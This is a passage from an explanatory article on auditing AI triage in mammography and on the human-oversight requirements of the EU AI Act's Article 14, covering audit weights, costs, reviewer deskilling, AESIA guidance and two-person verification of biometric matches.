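Deferred cases have a weight of 1. If the hospital audits 5% of the 900 kept cases in the example, each of the 45 audited cases has a weight of 20. If the person is right and the model is wrong on two of them, the hospital would estimate that people would have corrected 40 of the model's errors among the 900. With so few audits, the 95% interval runs from about five to 135.

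Small audits detect large drops in accuracy more reliably than slight ones. In the earlier example, a new scanner reduced the model's accuracy from 94.4% to 80%. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds six or more model errors among 45 audited cases, it would detect that drop about 91% of the time. It would also raise a false alarm in about 4% of periods when nothing had changed.

At $10 and 2.8 minutes per reading, 45 audits cost $450 and take a radiologist about two hours. Reviewing the 100 deferred cases costs $1,000, so the audit adds 45% to the cost of review. If a panel of five has to supply the correct answers, that adds another $2,250 at the same rate, and specialists may charge more. Waiting for cancer registry data is cheaper but can take years.

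Finding out whether people outperform the model on a particular type of case costs more. Suppose people are right ten percentage points more often than the model, and exactly one of the two is right on 30% of such cases. The hospital would need about 230 audited cases of that type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the type makes up 5% of kept cases, purely random selection would require about 4,600 audits, or $46,000. The hospital can instead audit suspicious types more often and correct for this with the weights, as long as every kept case has some chance of being selected.

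The hospital should mix audit cases into the ordinary queue so that the reviewer can't tell which cases are audits. This also makes it harder for the reviewer to infer that the model was unsure about a case just because it is in the queue. Once the reviewer has answered, the hospital can reveal the model's output and act on any disagreement, so that the patient also benefits.

Blind readings remain useful after a model update. The hospital can run the new version on the audited cases and recalculate how much its errors overlap with people's, with little extra work. Answers that reviewers gave after seeing the old version's output cannot be used for this, because they partly reflect the old version's errors.

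Reviewers who rarely read routine cases could lose some of their skill at them. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled do not establish what happens to skills over longer periods. Repeating some audits each year with comparable cases would show whether reviewers' accuracy was falling. It would also give reviewers a little practice on routine cases, though 45 in every 1,000 is unlikely to replace a normal workload.

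### What Article 14 requires

European Union law will also limit how selective human review can be. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

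None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable to these dates, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also lets the Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the rules for a mammography system may still change.

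Sending some cases to people does not take a system out of the high-risk category. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement does not affect the classification under the Commission's guidance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For most of these systems, it does not require a person to check every decision, so selective review could comply if someone can also intervene in the cases the router leaves to the model. A hospital could defend this more easily with audit results showing how often the model was wrong on those cases.

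The Spanish supervisor, AESIA, takes a stricter view. In guidance from December 2025, it says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many, and advises against relying on review after the fact. A design like MASAI's fits this advice because a radiologist reads every examination, but a router that leaves 90% of decisions to a model does not. The guidance is not part of the Act, and other national authorities may read Article 14 differently.

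AESIA also suggests testing reviewers for automation bias with a mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, for use only in test environments. This would measure how often people catch planted errors, though people who know they are being tested may look harder. The test should also include correct outputs, to show whether reviewers override them needlessly. Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, but the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, and using it still made their decisions worse in some cases.

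Remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in camera footage by searching a database of faces, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A router can't skip this step, even when the model is confident. It can still decide which possible matches to put forward, since the rule applies only to identifications that somebody intends to act on.

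The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Much forensic face comparison falls within these areas, so the requirement may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

A second person adds less protection the more the two people's errors overlap. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 1%. If their judgments on those matches have a κ of 0.4, both will confirm 4.6%. The recital that explains the rule, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two. An operator who has seen a high match score may be inclined to confirm the match, and so may a second person who has seen the same score. The two checks would be more independent if both people recorded their judgments before seeing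 the score or each other's answer. These blind judgments are also needed to measure how independent the checks are.
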